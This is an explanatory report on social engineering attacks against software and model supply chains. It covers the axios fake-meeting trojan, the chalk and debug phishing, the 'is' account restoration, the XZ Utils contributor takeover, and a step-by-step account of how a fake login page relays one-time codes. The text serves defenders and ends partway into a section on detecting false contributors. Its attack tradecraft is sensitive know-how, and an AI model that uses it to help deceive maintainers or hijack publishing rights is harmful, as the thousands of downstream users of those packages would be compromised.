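# Social engineering attacks on software supply chains and model registries

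## How AI software is published and whom its users trust

A software supply chain consists of the outside components, tools and services that go into a program before anyone runs it. Most of an AI application usually comes from strangers, including libraries of ready-made code, a prepared operating environment and a trained model. In a supply chain attack, an attacker alters one of these components so that everyone who downloads it also receives the attacker's code. Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up access or doing something they would refuse if they knew who was asking. Attackers combine the two when they deceive a maintainer, a person with the right to change a project and publish its releases, and then use that right to attack everyone who depends on the project.

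A small application that answers employees' questions about their company's documents may contain only a few hundred lines written by its developer. It downloads the rest from three registries, which supply a Python library for calling language models (the systems behind chatbots), a base container image, and a model that the application loads by name to find passages relevant to a question. Different people control what each registry delivers.

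### The Python library

A package registry is a public service from which programs download the libraries they depend on. JavaScript developers mostly use npm, and Python developers use the Python Package Index (PyPI). PyPI holds roughly 9.9 million releases. Anyone can open an account and publish there without prior review, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects a day.

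When the developer installs the library, the installer looks up its name on PyPI, picks the newest version that fits the developer's constraints and downloads it. It then does the same for every library that this one needs, and for the libraries those need. Some packages also include an install script, which runs automatically during installation. *Batten Down Your Packages*, Google's guidance on supply chain attacks (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), reports that npm turned install scripts off by default in July 2026. This removes one way for an attacker to run code, but a library's ordinary code still runs as soon as the application loads it, usually with access to everything the application can read, including the keys it uses for paid calls to language models.

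Some maintainers publish releases by hand from their own computers. Others use a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, builds and publishes the software. Each pipeline job runs on a machine called a runner. In both cases, the registry checks that the uploader is authorized, usually through an access token, which is a string that lets a program act for an account without a password.

Someone who steals a PyPI token cannot use it to delete the project or to add or remove collaborators, according to the Python Software Foundation's *PyPI now supports uploading via API token* (2019). These limits protect the project better than its users, because an attacker can reach users just by uploading a release. The tokens are also long-lived, so a thief does not have to use one immediately. Trusted publishing removes the stored token. The registry instead accepts releases from one named build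 pipeline, which identifies itself with a token that soon expires, so anyone who can change that pipeline can control what is released.

If the developer requested the library by name alone, without specifying a version, any of its maintainers could change what the application receives tomorrow. So could anyone who holds one of their tokens or can alter the pipeline. The same is true of every library it depends on. Requesting a library by name alone is common. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs of LiteLLM, a popular library of this kind that attackers poisoned in March 2026, fetched the latest version each time.

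Fixing the version number does not guarantee that a release's files stay the same. Until July 2026, a publisher could add new files to a release of any age, so even an old, trusted version could contain new files. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes the change that closed this gap, which no attacker is known to have exploited. A lock file gives stronger protection because it records a fingerprint of every file, and the installer refuses any file that does not match. As long as the developer does not change the lock file, the application will not install anything new that a maintainer publishes.

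Developers often cannot see who published a release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) compared the public records of five registries and found that npm names the publishing account for every release. PyPI names a publisher only when the upload carries a signed record of its origin, and about 60% of the PyPI packages in the main samples had no release with such a record.

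### The base container image

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, including operating system files. Container registries store these images. Docker Hub is the best-known public registry, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes another, on a platform better known for models. Most developers start from a base image, such as a small Linux system with Python installed, and add their own program.

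A developer refers to a base image by its namespace, name and tag. The namespace is the owner part of the full name, and readers take it as a sign of who published the image. The tag is a movable version label. It points to a digest, a fingerprint of the image's exact contents that changes if even one byte changes. When a machine requests an image by tag, the registry looks up the digest the tag points to at that moment and delivers the matching image.

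Publishers move tags so that users get updates without having to edit anything. An image tagged with a Python version, for example, gets security fixes every few weeks. But someone who steals the publisher's token can move the tag too. An application that uses the tag therefore depends on everyone who can publish to that namespace, and on the people behind each package that the publisher installed while building the image. A developer who requests the image by its digest gets the same bytes every time, but no fixes until they choose a new digest.

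Tags on source code work the same way, and build pipelines often fetch their own tools by tag. PyPI advises maintainers to refer to those tools by the fingerprint of an exact revision instead, because tags "are writeable".

### The model

A model registry stores trained AI models, each made up of weights (the numbers that training produced), configuration files and sometimes program code. Many companies run one internally. The largest public one, Hugging Face, hosts more than two million models, and there too anyone with an account can publish. Models, like images, are identified by a namespace and a name.

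An application that loads a model by name alone receives whatever the model's repository holds at that moment. If the application checks the registry each time it starts, the model can change between starts without any action by the developer, whereas a new library or base image normally arrives when the developer rebuilds the application. As with libraries and base images, the developer can request an exact revision of the model.

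More people may be able to change the model than users would guess from its name. Hugging Face gives each member of an organisation one of four roles. A member with the "read" role can only view repositories, and a "contributor" can change only the repositories they created. A member with the "write" role can create, delete or rename any repository in the organisation's namespace and edit the files inside it, and an "admin" can do at least as much. The security of a well-known laboratory's model thus depends on every colleague with the write role, including people who have never worked on the model, and on how well each of them protects their tokens. Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups* describes how to limit members to certain repositories, a feature available only to enterprise customers.

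Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* points out that several widely used model file formats can run code when a program loads them. A changed model can therefore do much of what a changed library can.

### Deceiving people and exploiting flaws

An attacker can try to gain one of these publishing rights through social engineering or by exploiting a technical flaw. In social engineering, the attacker deceives a person, for example by capturing a maintainer's password with a fake login page, posing as a made-up colleague, or getting a job candidate to run a program during an interview. An attacker who exploits a flaw in software or its configuration doesn't need to trick anyone into helping.

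Attackers compromise packages on the same registries both by deceiving people and by exploiting build systems. PyPI's (2025) review of the year included a widespread phishing attack on its users and a campaign that extracted tokens through GitHub build pipelines. Vanderlee and Carrera describe a similar pair from 2026. In March, a North Korean group took over the npm account behind axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads, by deceiving its maintainer. Between February and May, a criminal group known as TeamPCP compromised a long series of packages. Some of these attacks began with a risky setting in GitHub's build service that could give an outsider a project's secrets and the right to change its code.

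Downstream users find it hard to tell an attack through the false login page from one through the build setting, since both can end with a malicious release under a trusted name. But the two need different defenses. A login method that works only on the genuine site would stop the false login page and leave the build setting exposed. Many campaigns also combine deception with technical attacks. Attackers can use a token from one deceived maintainer to publish the first malicious release, then use the tokens it collects to access other projects whose maintainers they never contacted.

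Typosquatting is a different kind of deception, in which the attacker publishes a new package under a name that resembles a popular one and waits for someone to mistype the original. It fools the person installing the package but doesn't change who can publish to the real project.

### From first access to stolen data

An attack on the example application would pass through four stages:

1. **Gaining access.** The attacker obtains the right to publish something the application uses, for instance by tricking a maintainer of the Python library into revealing a token.
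2. **Widening it.** The poisoned release runs on developers' computers and on runners, where it finds tokens for other packages, images and models.
3. **Keeping it.** The attacker arranges persistence, which is access that survives a restart, a password change or the removal of the first malicious file. An extra token on a hijacked account can be enough.
4. **Taking data.** The attacker copies out what the access was for: the company's documents, its keys for language models, its source code or its own trained models. The technical term is exfiltration.

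Real attacks do not always follow this order. Stolen credentials are both a goal of the attack and a way to spread it. PyPI describes a cycle in which tokens stolen from one group of developers give access to the next group of packages, which continues as long as the thefts yield new tokens. Some attackers skip a stage. For example, an attacker who only wants to empty cryptocurrency wallets may not need lasting access.

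### How common these attacks are

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, keeps a public collection of reports on malicious packages. Vanderlee and Carrera reported in July 2026 that the number of packages identified in the collection rose by 1,444%, or more than fifteenfold, from 2024 to 2025. This figure mostly does not measure takeovers of trusted projects.

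OpenSSF accepts reports of hijacked packages, typosquats, packages that imitate a company's internal ones, and packages that security researchers publish as tests. In November 2025 it also took in reports of many npm packages built to collect cryptocurrency from tea.xyz, a scheme that rewards open-source developers. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes how Amazon's researchers found them. The packages held no overtly malicious code. Scripts generated them under names like "amazing_wallaby_z3n", and each received its own record, such as OSV's *MAL-2025-83130* (2025) for that package.

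This one campaign probably accounts for most of the jump. It makes up about four-fifths of the 188,538 npm packages that Amazon had identified by mid-May 2026, going by AWS's *Amazon Inspector Security Research*. Amazon identified only 619 in April 2026. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows that the two malicious versions of axios share a single OpenSSF record. A count of records therefore gives the hijacking of one of the most downloaded libraries in the world the same weight as one package from this campaign.

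Other counts for the same year are very different. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* lists 7,197 malware advisories for npm in 2025, up 69% from 4,268. That is less than a twentieth of the number of reward-farming packages, so GitHub must have left nearly all of those out. According to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026), the security company ReversingLabs found more than 10,000 malicious packages, a rise of 73%, although its detections on PyPI fell from 1,575 to 891. Sonatype, which sells tools for blocking such packages, counted 454,600. It classed 55.9% of them as abuse of the registry, 27.5% as merely unwanted (a group that includes empty packages) and only 3.9% as stealing secrets.

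The best figures on takeovers come from Santos-Grueiro's census of npm advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. To exclude packages created for an attack, it counts only those with at least three clean versions published 30 days or more before the first malicious one. It found that attackers hit 1,654 established packages in only 33 incidents, and a single takeover can spread through hundreds of packages. The true numbers are higher, because the census misses attacks without a published advisory.

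*Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026), written for the security company Rubrik, counts attacks by incident across all kinds of software supply chain. Of 461 incidents between January and late July 2026, 5.0% involved stolen npm or GitHub tokens, 3.5% involved phishing of maintainers, and 5.4% involved typosquatting. These shares are probably too low, since public reports often leave out how an attacker got in. Even so, typosquatting's lead over the other two methods is much smaller when a thousand lookalike packages from one campaign count as one incident.

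Vanderlee and Carrera state with high confidence that very large compromises of open-source packages increased markedly in 2025 and early 2026. They find with the same confidence that the older form of supply chain attack, in which intruders tamper with a supplier's own source code or the channel that delivers its updates, remains rare. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds made this older form famous. Google's explanation is that poisoning an open-source package takes far less planning and far fewer resources.

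The older form can still be worth the effort for attackers. In the most serious recent case, North Korean attackers deceived a developer at a cryptocurrency firm, altered the firm's software to target a single customer and stole about $1.4 billion. The older form is also harder to notice. The community usually discovers and publicises a poisoned package quickly, whereas intruders held the servers that deliver updates for the text editor Notepad++ from June to December 2025. Such attacks may therefore seem rarer than they are, because some have not been noticed yet.

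## Impersonating companies, registries and colleagues to reach a maintainer

An attacker can gain a maintainer's publishing rights by deception in three main ways. The attacker can trick the maintainer into installing malware, which captures the computer and every account open on it. The attacker can use a fake login page to capture the password and any code entered with it. Or the attacker can ask for access on a false pretext and have the maintainer grant it. Two-factor login, which maintainers are often told to turn on, requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It makes a stolen password less useful but doesn't stop malware or a false pretext, and some forms fail even against a fake login page.

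### The fake meeting behind the axios compromise

Axios lets JavaScript programs send requests over the web. After attackers published two malicious versions of it on 31 March 2026, its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, wrote a post-mortem on GitHub. Solar Designer (2026) copied much of the post-mortem to the oss-security mailing list. OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers* calls the case the most detailed documented example of its kind.

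About two weeks before the malicious release, someone contacted Saayman posing as the founder of a real company, which The Hacker News describes as well known. The attackers had copied the founder's likeness and the company's identity. They invited Saayman to a workspace on Slack, a workplace chat service. The workspace was on the real Slack, so there was no false web address for him to notice. It had the company's branding and a plausible name, and its channels shared LinkedIn posts that Saayman presumes led to the real company's account. It also had profiles, which he presumes were fake, of the company's team and several other open-source maintainers.

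The profiles of other maintainers may have been more convincing than the branding. A maintainer can't easily check a company they have never dealt with, but familiar names in the member list suggest that other people have already checked it.

The attackers then scheduled a Microsoft Teams meeting that a group of people seemed to be attending. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his system was out of date. He installed the supposedly missing software because he assumed it had to do with Teams. It was a remote access trojan, malware that gave the attackers control of his computer, and they used it to obtain his npm credentials.

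The timing of the request helped the attackers. In *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (2026), Willison, a software developer, writes that he often has to install meeting software at the last moment and clicks "yes" to everything as fast as he can so he doesn't join late.

Saayman's timeline shows how quickly the rest happened:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
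| Mid-March 2026 | The attackers first contact Saayman. |
| 30 March, 05:57 | A new package, plain-crypto-js, appears on npm in a harmless version. |
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attackers publish axios 1.14.1, which installs a malicious version of plain-crypto-js. |
| 31 March, about 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4 with the same addition. Outsiders detect the attack and begin to report it. |
| 31 March, 01:38 | Another axios maintainer proposes marking both versions as unsafe to use and contacts npm. |
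| 31 March, 03:15 | The malicious axios versions disappear from npm. |
| 31 March, 03:29 | plain-crypto-js disappears too. |

The attackers spent two weeks preparing. Although they deleted the first public warnings, their malicious axios release stayed online for just under three hours. That time was valuable to them because so many projects download axios.

Microsoft (2026) found that the attackers left the source code of axios unchanged and only added plain-crypto-js as a dependency. They had published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js the day before, so that the new package would have a short publishing history and attract less suspicion. The malicious version had an install script that downloaded a remote access trojan for Windows, macOS or Linux. Axios would have kept working normally, so a developer who tested it after the update might have noticed nothing wrong.

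### The group behind the attack

Google and Microsoft both attribute the compromise to a North Korean group, which Google calls UNC1069 and Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft lists five more names that other security companies use: BlueNoroff, STARDUST CHOLLIMA, Alluring Pisces, CageyChameleon and CryptoCore. The names are not exact synonyms, because each company defines a group by the activity it has observed, and Microsoft says only that its group "overlaps" with the others. Google dates the group's activity to at least 2018, and Microsoft dates it to at least March 2020.

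Google based its attribution on the malware and the servers. According to Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, the trojan was an updated version of one they had already attributed to UNC1069. Both versions contact their server in the same way, identify themselves with the same unusual text and put further malware in the same temporary folders. A VPN node (a relay that hides a user's location) that the group had used before also connected to the server used in the attack. Microsoft linked both the server and the npm account that created plain-crypto-js to Sapphire Sleet.

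The two companies examined much of the same infrastructure, so their findings are not fully independent. But Saayman's description of the approach adds a different kind of evidence. He recognised what had happened to him in a report Google had published seven weeks before the attack.

*UNC1069 Targets Cryptocurrency Sector with New Tooling and AI-Enabled Social Engineering* (Inman and Hernandez, 2026) describes an attack on someone at a financial technology company that works with cryptocurrency. The attackers hijacked the Telegram account of an executive at another cryptocurrency company and used it to start a conversation with the victim. After building some trust, they sent a link for booking a 30-minute meeting, which took place on a website that imitated Zoom. The call appeared to have audio problems, and the page offered commands that would supposedly fix them, one of which installed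 malware.

The attackers put seven families of malware on that one computer and took saved passwords, browser data, Telegram data and notes. Google's investigators think the attackers wanted the data both to steal cryptocurrency and to impersonate this victim in later attacks. This would explain how they got the executive's Telegram account. The security researcher Taylor Monahan told The Hacker News that the group has a history of taking over the accounts of company founders and investors, then using them to approach "the next round of people".

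The "AI" in the report's title refers to the attackers' methods. Inman and Hernandez name cryptocurrency start-ups, software developers and venture capital firms as the usual targets, and the report does not show a campaign against AI laboratories. Monahan saw the move to open-source maintainers as new and worrying.

The group may have been interested in credentials for publishing packages before then. The Hacker News notes that Kaspersky and Huntress, two security companies, documented the same kind of fake call in 2025. The malware in those attacks could collect secrets for npm, RubyGems and the Python, Rust and .NET package tools, as well as browser passwords. An attacker looking for cryptocurrency could therefore also have gained the ability to publish a library.

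In June 2026 the group's activity reached AI developers more directly. A later report by Microsoft (2026) describes malicious versions of more than 140 packages from Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The attackers had taken over one maintainer's npm account that could publish across the whole project. Microsoft found that the servers and methods matched earlier Sapphire Sleet activity. The takeover alone does not show that anyone deceived the maintainer.

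### Maintainers who refused the update

After the axios attack, several other maintainers of some of the most widely used npm packages told the security company Socket that they had received similar approaches. The Hacker News names Jordan Harband, John-David Dalton (who created Lodash), Matteo Collina (lead maintainer of Fastify) and Scott Motte (who created dotenv), among others. The attackers also approached Socket's engineers.

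Attackers invited Pelle Wessman, a maintainer of the testing tool mocha, to record a podcast on a site that turned out to be a copy of Streamyard, a live broadcasting service. Once the call began, the site showed a technically plausible error and prompted him to download an app to fix it. When he refused, the attackers asked him to run a command instead. He refused that too, and they erased their conversations and disappeared.

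Someone claiming to represent a company called Openfort contacted Jean Burellier, who works on Node.js and Express, on LinkedIn. After some conversation, he joined two Slack workspaces and ended up in a private channel with no other visible members. The attackers then invited him to a fake Teams call, where the page displayed a prompt to update a Teams component. He declined and suggested meeting another time. The attackers removed him from both workspaces and deleted the messages.

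Both men got as far as the call and stopped when asked to run something, without having to prove that the company was fake. Offering to reschedule, as Burellier did, is a useful precaution, since a real business contact would normally accept a new date. A maintainer can also propose a service they already use and open the call from their own link.

These accounts can't show how often the method succeeds, because maintainers who refused have good reason to come forward, while some who installed the update may not know they were attacked. Attempts continued despite the publicity. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* reports that Collina nearly fell for a Slack message on 2 April, two days after npm removed the malicious versions of axios.

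By September 2026, attackers were using fake video calls to target maintainers of Rust packages, known as crates. *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a warning from Rust's security team about these calls. The attackers claimed that the target's computer was missing an audio codec, a component needed to play sound. Their techniques matched those of North Korean groups, but it was unclear whether the calls were part of earlier campaigns against Rust.

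One such attack came to light on 20 August. *Supply chain attack on arrayref* (Goregaokar, 2026) describes how someone republished the popular crate arrayref so that it depended on a malicious package. The attack also affected two other crates by the same author, internment and append-only-vec. A stolen account or token would explain why one author's crates changed together, but not how the attacker got it.

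Attackers were asking developers to run code before they began using fake meetings. GitHub's *Security alert* (2023) warned of a small campaign against the personal accounts of technology workers, many of them in cryptocurrency, blockchain or online gambling. The attackers invited their targets to collaborate on a code repository. Anyone who downloaded and ran the project also installed malicious npm packages.

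OpenSourceMalware describes another campaign, Contagious Interview, which is linked to North Korea and dates back to at least 2022. Its operators pose as recruiters and give candidates a demonstration project to run, or send them to an interview page where the camera appears to be broken. A developer who would distrust an unexpected attachment may accept any of these requests, because running other people's code and installing meeting software are normal parts of the job.

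### The fake npm login that took over chalk and debug

Attackers who only want a maintainer's login can skip weeks of conversation. In September 2025 Josh Junon, who maintained the JavaScript packages chalk and debug, received an email that appeared to come from npm's support team. It threatened to lock his account temporarily unless he updated his two-factor login. The sender's address used npmjs.help, a domain the attackers had registered three days earlier, instead of npm's real domain, npmjs.com.

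Junon had two-factor login turned on, and the email used it as the pretext. He followed the link and logged in. According to OpenSourceMalware, the page captured his username, his password and the current code from his authenticator app. He later said he should have noticed, but he was doing several things at once in a stressful week.

The attackers then added malicious code to at least 18 popular packages, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported on the day of the attack. Together, the packages had more than 2.6 billion downloads a week, according to a post on a University of Calgary site. The code looked for cryptocurrency payments and replaced the recipient's address with an attacker's address.

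Aikido, a Belgian security company that scans new package releases, noticed the code within minutes, and the malicious versions were gone within hours. The Calgary post cites an estimate that the direct losses came to a few cents. The losses were small because detection was fast and the attackers' aim was narrow, not because the account was hard to take over. Krebs on Security cites experts who warned that slightly different code could have caused a far more serious outbreak.

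Junon was one target in a longer series of attacks. Two months earlier, a maintainer of eslint-config-prettier, a package that helps developers format their code consistently, had followed a link to npnjs.com, with an "n" in place of the "m". The page captured an npm access token, which the attacker used to publish four malicious versions without touching the project's GitHub repository. A 2026 conference talk, *a phishy case study*, treats npm as the first target in that year's wave of phishing.

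Users of other registries soon received similar messages. On 12 September 2025, four days after the attack on Junon, the Rust Project's *crates.io phishing campaign* (2025) warned users of crates.io, the Rust package registry, about emails from rustfoundation.dev, a domain the Rust Foundation did not control. The emails claimed that someone had compromised the registry and asked users to log in to limit the damage to their packages. The apparent aim was to steal GitHub logins, and the Rust Project had no evidence of any compromise. PyPI users also faced widespread phishing that year.

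Users can't rely on spotting the wrong address. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2025) points out that npm has two official domains, npmjs.com and npmjs.org. A busy maintainer has to remember that both are genuine and npmjs.help is not. DomainTools says fake login pages are still among the most common and effective ways to steal credentials. The broader series of npm compromises led CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, to issue an alert.

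### How a fake site passes on a one-time code

Junon's authenticator app worked as intended. When a user sets up such an app, the website gives it a secret key, *K*, and keeps a copy. From then on, the app and the website can each calculate the same short code from that key and the current time *t*, in seconds:

code = six digits taken from *H*(*K*, ⌊*t*/30⌋)

*H* is a function that scrambles its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can work back from the code to the key. The brackets mean rounding down, so the code changes every 30 seconds. The website treats a correct code as proof that the user has the device that holds *K*.

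The website's address doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. The code is equally valid whichever page the user types it into, and an attacker can exploit this by standing between the user and the real site:

1. The maintainer enters a username and password on the fake page.
2. The attacker's server immediately enters them on the genuine site, which asks for a code.
3. The fake page asks the maintainer for the code.
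4. The maintainer types it in, and the attacker's server passes it on before it expires.
5. The genuine site accepts the code and opens a session for the attacker.

The genuine site receives only a correct password followed by a correct code. A code sent by text message has the same weakness, because the user can read it and type it into the wrong page. Shortening the code's lifetime would not help much, since a computer can pass it on in well under a second.

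### Why a passkey does not work on the fake site

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of matching keys. The private key stays with the user, on a device or in a password manager, and the website keeps only the public key. To log someone in, the website sends a random number called a challenge. The user's device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A hardware security key works the same way but keeps the private key inside a small device that the user plugs in or taps.

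Two features of this login defeat the fake page. First, each passkey belongs to a particular web domain, and the browser will only offer it there. On npmjs.help, the browser would look for a passkey belonging to npmjs.help and find none. Second, the signed data includes the address that the browser is actually visiting:

signature = Sign(private key, challenge and website address)

Even if an attacker forwarded npm's challenge to the fake page and got a signature there, npm would reject the signature because it would contain the wrong address. The user also has no code to read out or copy by mistake. The browser compares addresses exactly, so the protection doesn't depend on the user being alert.

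An account with a phishing-resistant login is still only as well protected as the weakest login it accepts. If a site accepts either a passkey or a one-time code, an attacker can use a fake page to collect the code. Recovery codes, which let a user back in after losing a device, can be phished the same way, and OpenSourceMalware advises keeping them offline. Access tokens also bypass the login, so the attacker who stole the eslint-config-prettier token could publish with it directly.

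An attack in spring 2026 targeted both developers' logins and their computers. Help Net Security reports that Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF warned about someone on Slack impersonating a well-known Linux Foundation figure. The impersonator's link led to a fake Google Workspace page that asked for a login and a verification code, then told the developer to install a "Google certificate". On some Macs, a script also installed a malicious program.

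The certificate is especially dangerous because browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the genuine site, and installing a false one can let an attacker read encrypted traffic. Passkeys rely on the browser identifying the site's address correctly, so they can also fail if an attacker can redirect a computer's traffic and present a certificate the computer trusts. Robinson advised developers to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel they already know, even when the requester's name is familiar.

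### The owner who restored a hijacked account

OpenSourceMalware describes a July 2025 attack on the npm package "is" in which the attacker first compromised a former maintainer's account. The attacker then contacted the primary maintainer, Jordan Harband, and claimed that npm had removed that account by mistake. Harband added it back, so the attacker needed neither Harband's password nor malware on his computer.

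Harband later said he had been irritated that npm would remove an owner without telling the others. That irritation helped the attacker. The story made npm seem at fault and the colleague seem wronged. It also made the request seem small, since Harband was only restoring access that the account had held before.

No login protection on Harband's account could have prevented this, because he was the real owner and was authorized to do what he did. He would have passed a passkey check. The attack had to be stopped earlier, by protecting the former maintainer's account, or later, by checking whether the request was genuine.

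Messaging the former maintainer's npm account would not have worked as a check, because the attacker controlled the account. Harband would have needed to contact his colleague another way, such as by calling a number he already had, or ask npm whether it had removed anyone. Either step takes a few minutes and can feel rude between people who know each other. The North Korean group also approached Harband, among other maintainers, in 2026, using a fake meeting.

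An attacker can make a similar request to a company help desk, posing as an employee who has lost a phone and asking for a password reset or a new login device. If the help desk agrees, the attacker may be able to register their own passkey, which the company's systems will then accept. Phishing-resistant login therefore needs an equally strict procedure for replacing lost devices.

### What AI added to the deception

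Saayman's statement that the attackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness could mean that they used AI-generated video or that they copied photographs. Inman and Hernandez report a case in which the victim said the fake Zoom call showed the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company in what looked like a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person. Google's investigators recovered no forensic evidence that could confirm this.

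The evidence that attackers use AI to prepare the attacks is stronger. Inman and Hernandez report that UNC1069 has used Google's Gemini to develop tools and research its targets, and other AI tools to edit images or videos. They also cite Kaspersky's claim that BlueNoroff used an OpenAI model to alter images. The operators of Contagious Interview set up front companies whose employees had AI-generated profile pictures. The FBI seized the domain of one of these companies, BlockNovas, in April 2025.

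None of this evidence shows how many more people fall for a lure made with AI's help. The failed attempts give some reason to think a realistic video matters less than it seems. Wessman and Burellier both joined a fake call and refused only when asked to install something. A better video might have kept them talking longer, but the attackers would still have made the same request.

AI probably helps attackers mainly by reducing the work. Targeting one maintainer can mean creating fake profiles for a company's employees and keeping up a conversation for weeks. Language models can do much of that writing, which would let a group approach more people at once. This is an inference from what the tools can do, as public accounts of the axios campaign do not show how its operators divided the work.

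Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon linked the surge in open-source attacks to a North Korean group and said that generative AI was already changing what malicious packages look like. This warning concerns the malware, which comes after the maintainer has lost control.

### Which protections would have stopped each attack

Two-factor login did not help in the axios case because it checks a person's identity only when they log in. The trojan was on the computer of someone entitled to use the account. It could copy access tokens stored in files and browser sessions that were already open, so the attackers did not need to pass the check themselves. A passkey or hardware key would have had the same limitation.

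npm's rules at the time made an open session especially useful. As of early 2026, according to OpenSourceMalware, someone with a valid session cookie (the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in) could change an account's email address, create new tokens or turn off two-factor login. npm did not ask for the password or a code again. Larsen and colleagues found that the axios maintainer's account had acquired a new email address under the attackers' control.

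Socket's chief executive, Feross Aboukhadijeh, argues that trusted publishing, which needs no stored token, doesn't help once a trojan is on the machine. OpenSourceMalware agrees that trusted publishing can't protect a compromised computer, but adds that the axios attack succeeded partly because the project still used a long-lived token for its older 0.x versions. Saayman thought he had already moved to trusted publishing.

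Removing that token would have taken away an easy way to publish, but it might not have stopped the attack. Datadog Security Labs found that the attackers had access to Saayman's GitHub account as well as his npm account, so they could have tried to change the project or its pipeline instead. That would have taken more steps, and another maintainer might have noticed any of them.

After the attack, Saayman reset all his devices and credentials, began moving the project to trusted publishing and immutable releases, and said he would start using a hardware key. These changes protect against stolen tokens and fake login pages, but another trojan on his main computer could still act in his name. OpenSourceMalware's most important recommendation is to keep a separate, clean machine for publishing. A fake meeting update would then infect a computer that holds no publishing credentials, provided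 the maintainer never logs in to publishing accounts on it.

Requiring a second approver could also have helped. A new release or a new owner would then take effect only after another maintainer confirmed it from a different account and computer. The attackers controlled one maintainer's accounts, so they would have had to deceive someone else too. But Datadog found that Saayman's account had higher permissions than that of the colleague who first responded, so the colleague could not revoke its access or stop the attackers from undoing the fixes. An approval rule would have failed in the same way if the most powerful account could switch it off by itself.

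This rule can also fail if the second approver relies on the first. In the "is" case, if Harband had passed the story on to a second maintainer who simply trusted him, two people would have approved the same false request. The second approver therefore has to contact the supposed colleague separately. Many small projects have only one active maintainer, so they cannot use this rule.

The table compares the protections for each of the three cases:

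| What the attacker captures | Password alone | One-time code | Passkey or hardware key | Second approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The computer** (axios) | No protection. The trojan can steal the password or use an open session. | No protection. The maintainer has already logged in. | No protection, for the same reason. | Can block the release, if the hijacked account cannot switch off the rule. |
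| **The login** (chalk and debug) | No protection. The maintainer types the password into the fake page. | No protection if the fake page passes the code on immediately. | Blocks the fake login, if the account accepts no weaker method. | Can block the release, because the attacker controls only one account. |
| **The maintainer's consent** ("is") | No protection. The real owner is logged in. | No protection, for the same reason. | No protection, for the same reason. | Helps only if the approver checks the request independently. |

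## Gaining publishing rights by becoming a trusted contributor

An attacker can also earn publishing rights, rather than steal them, by doing useful work for a project. Most open-source projects accept changes from strangers. A newcomer proposes a change, which GitHub calls a pull request, and a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it. Someone who keeps sending good changes may eventually receive the right to merge without asking, and later to publish releases.

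Login protections don't stop an attacker who has become a trusted contributor, because the attacker uses their own account, passkey and computer, and publishes with rights that the project meant to give them. Projects grant those rights because they need help. Many widely used libraries depend on one or two volunteers, who may be relieved when a capable stranger offers to share the work.

### How Jia Tan took over XZ Utils

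XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. Its lead maintainer was Lasse Collin, and its code history goes back to 2007. In January 2021 someone opened a GitHub account called JiaT75 under the name Jia Tan, which appears to be invented. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) traces what happened next through the project's public records.

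From late 2021, Jia Tan sent small patches to the XZ mailing list, mostly bug fixes and improvements. The account also worked on other projects and eventually submitted more than 500 patches. Much of this work was apparently good. *Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) notes that most of Jia Tan's contributions to XZ are still in the source code.

In 2022, several accounts complained on the XZ mailing list that the project was moving too slowly. They pressed Collin, who was already tired, to bring in another maintainer. The accounts appear to have been fake, and they had little other involvement with XZ. A maintainer might ignore one complaint, but several together suggested that users wanted a change, and Jia Tan was the obvious candidate for maintainer.

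By early 2023 Jia Tan was a co-maintainer. According to Nealon, Jia Tan first merged a pull request without anyone else's review in December 2022, ten months after writing their first accepted change. In March 2023 Jia Tan built and published their first release, version 5.4.2.

The attackers spent June 2023 to January 2024 preparing. A contributor called Hans Jansen, who has almost no other presence online, submitted changes that the backdoor later relied on. Collin, the honest maintainer, reworked them before Jia Tan merged them, and so unknowingly helped prepare the attack. Jia Tan also limited what an outside testing service could detect and gained control of the project's website.

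On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained the backdoor, without review by another maintainer. The backdoor affected sshd, the program that accepts remote logins on Linux servers, and could have let the attackers run commands on those servers. The standard version of sshd doesn't use XZ Utils, but Debian, Ubuntu and other large Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded a component of XZ. Jansen later reappeared to ask Debian to adopt the next version, 5.6.1.

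Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor by chance. After a system upgrade, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and at first thought he had found a performance problem. He told Debian and Red Hat privately on 28 March and published a warning the next day. The compromised versions had only begun to reach popular distributions, although Fedora confirmed that one of its recent releases included them.

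The backdoored release had been public for 35 days by then. A release cooldown, which delays installing a new version until it has been public for a set time, would have blocked it only if the delay was longer than 35 days. More than two years passed between Jia Tan's first patches and the backdoor, whereas the attackers behind the axios compromise spent about two weeks on their maintainer.

### Searching contribution records for false contributors

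Jia Tan left a long public record, so researchers have asked whether software could have flagged the account before the backdoor appeared. Nealon collected GitHub data on XZ and 19 other projects connected with systemd, which manages services on many Linux systems. The data covered 1,996 people who had submitted at least one pull request.

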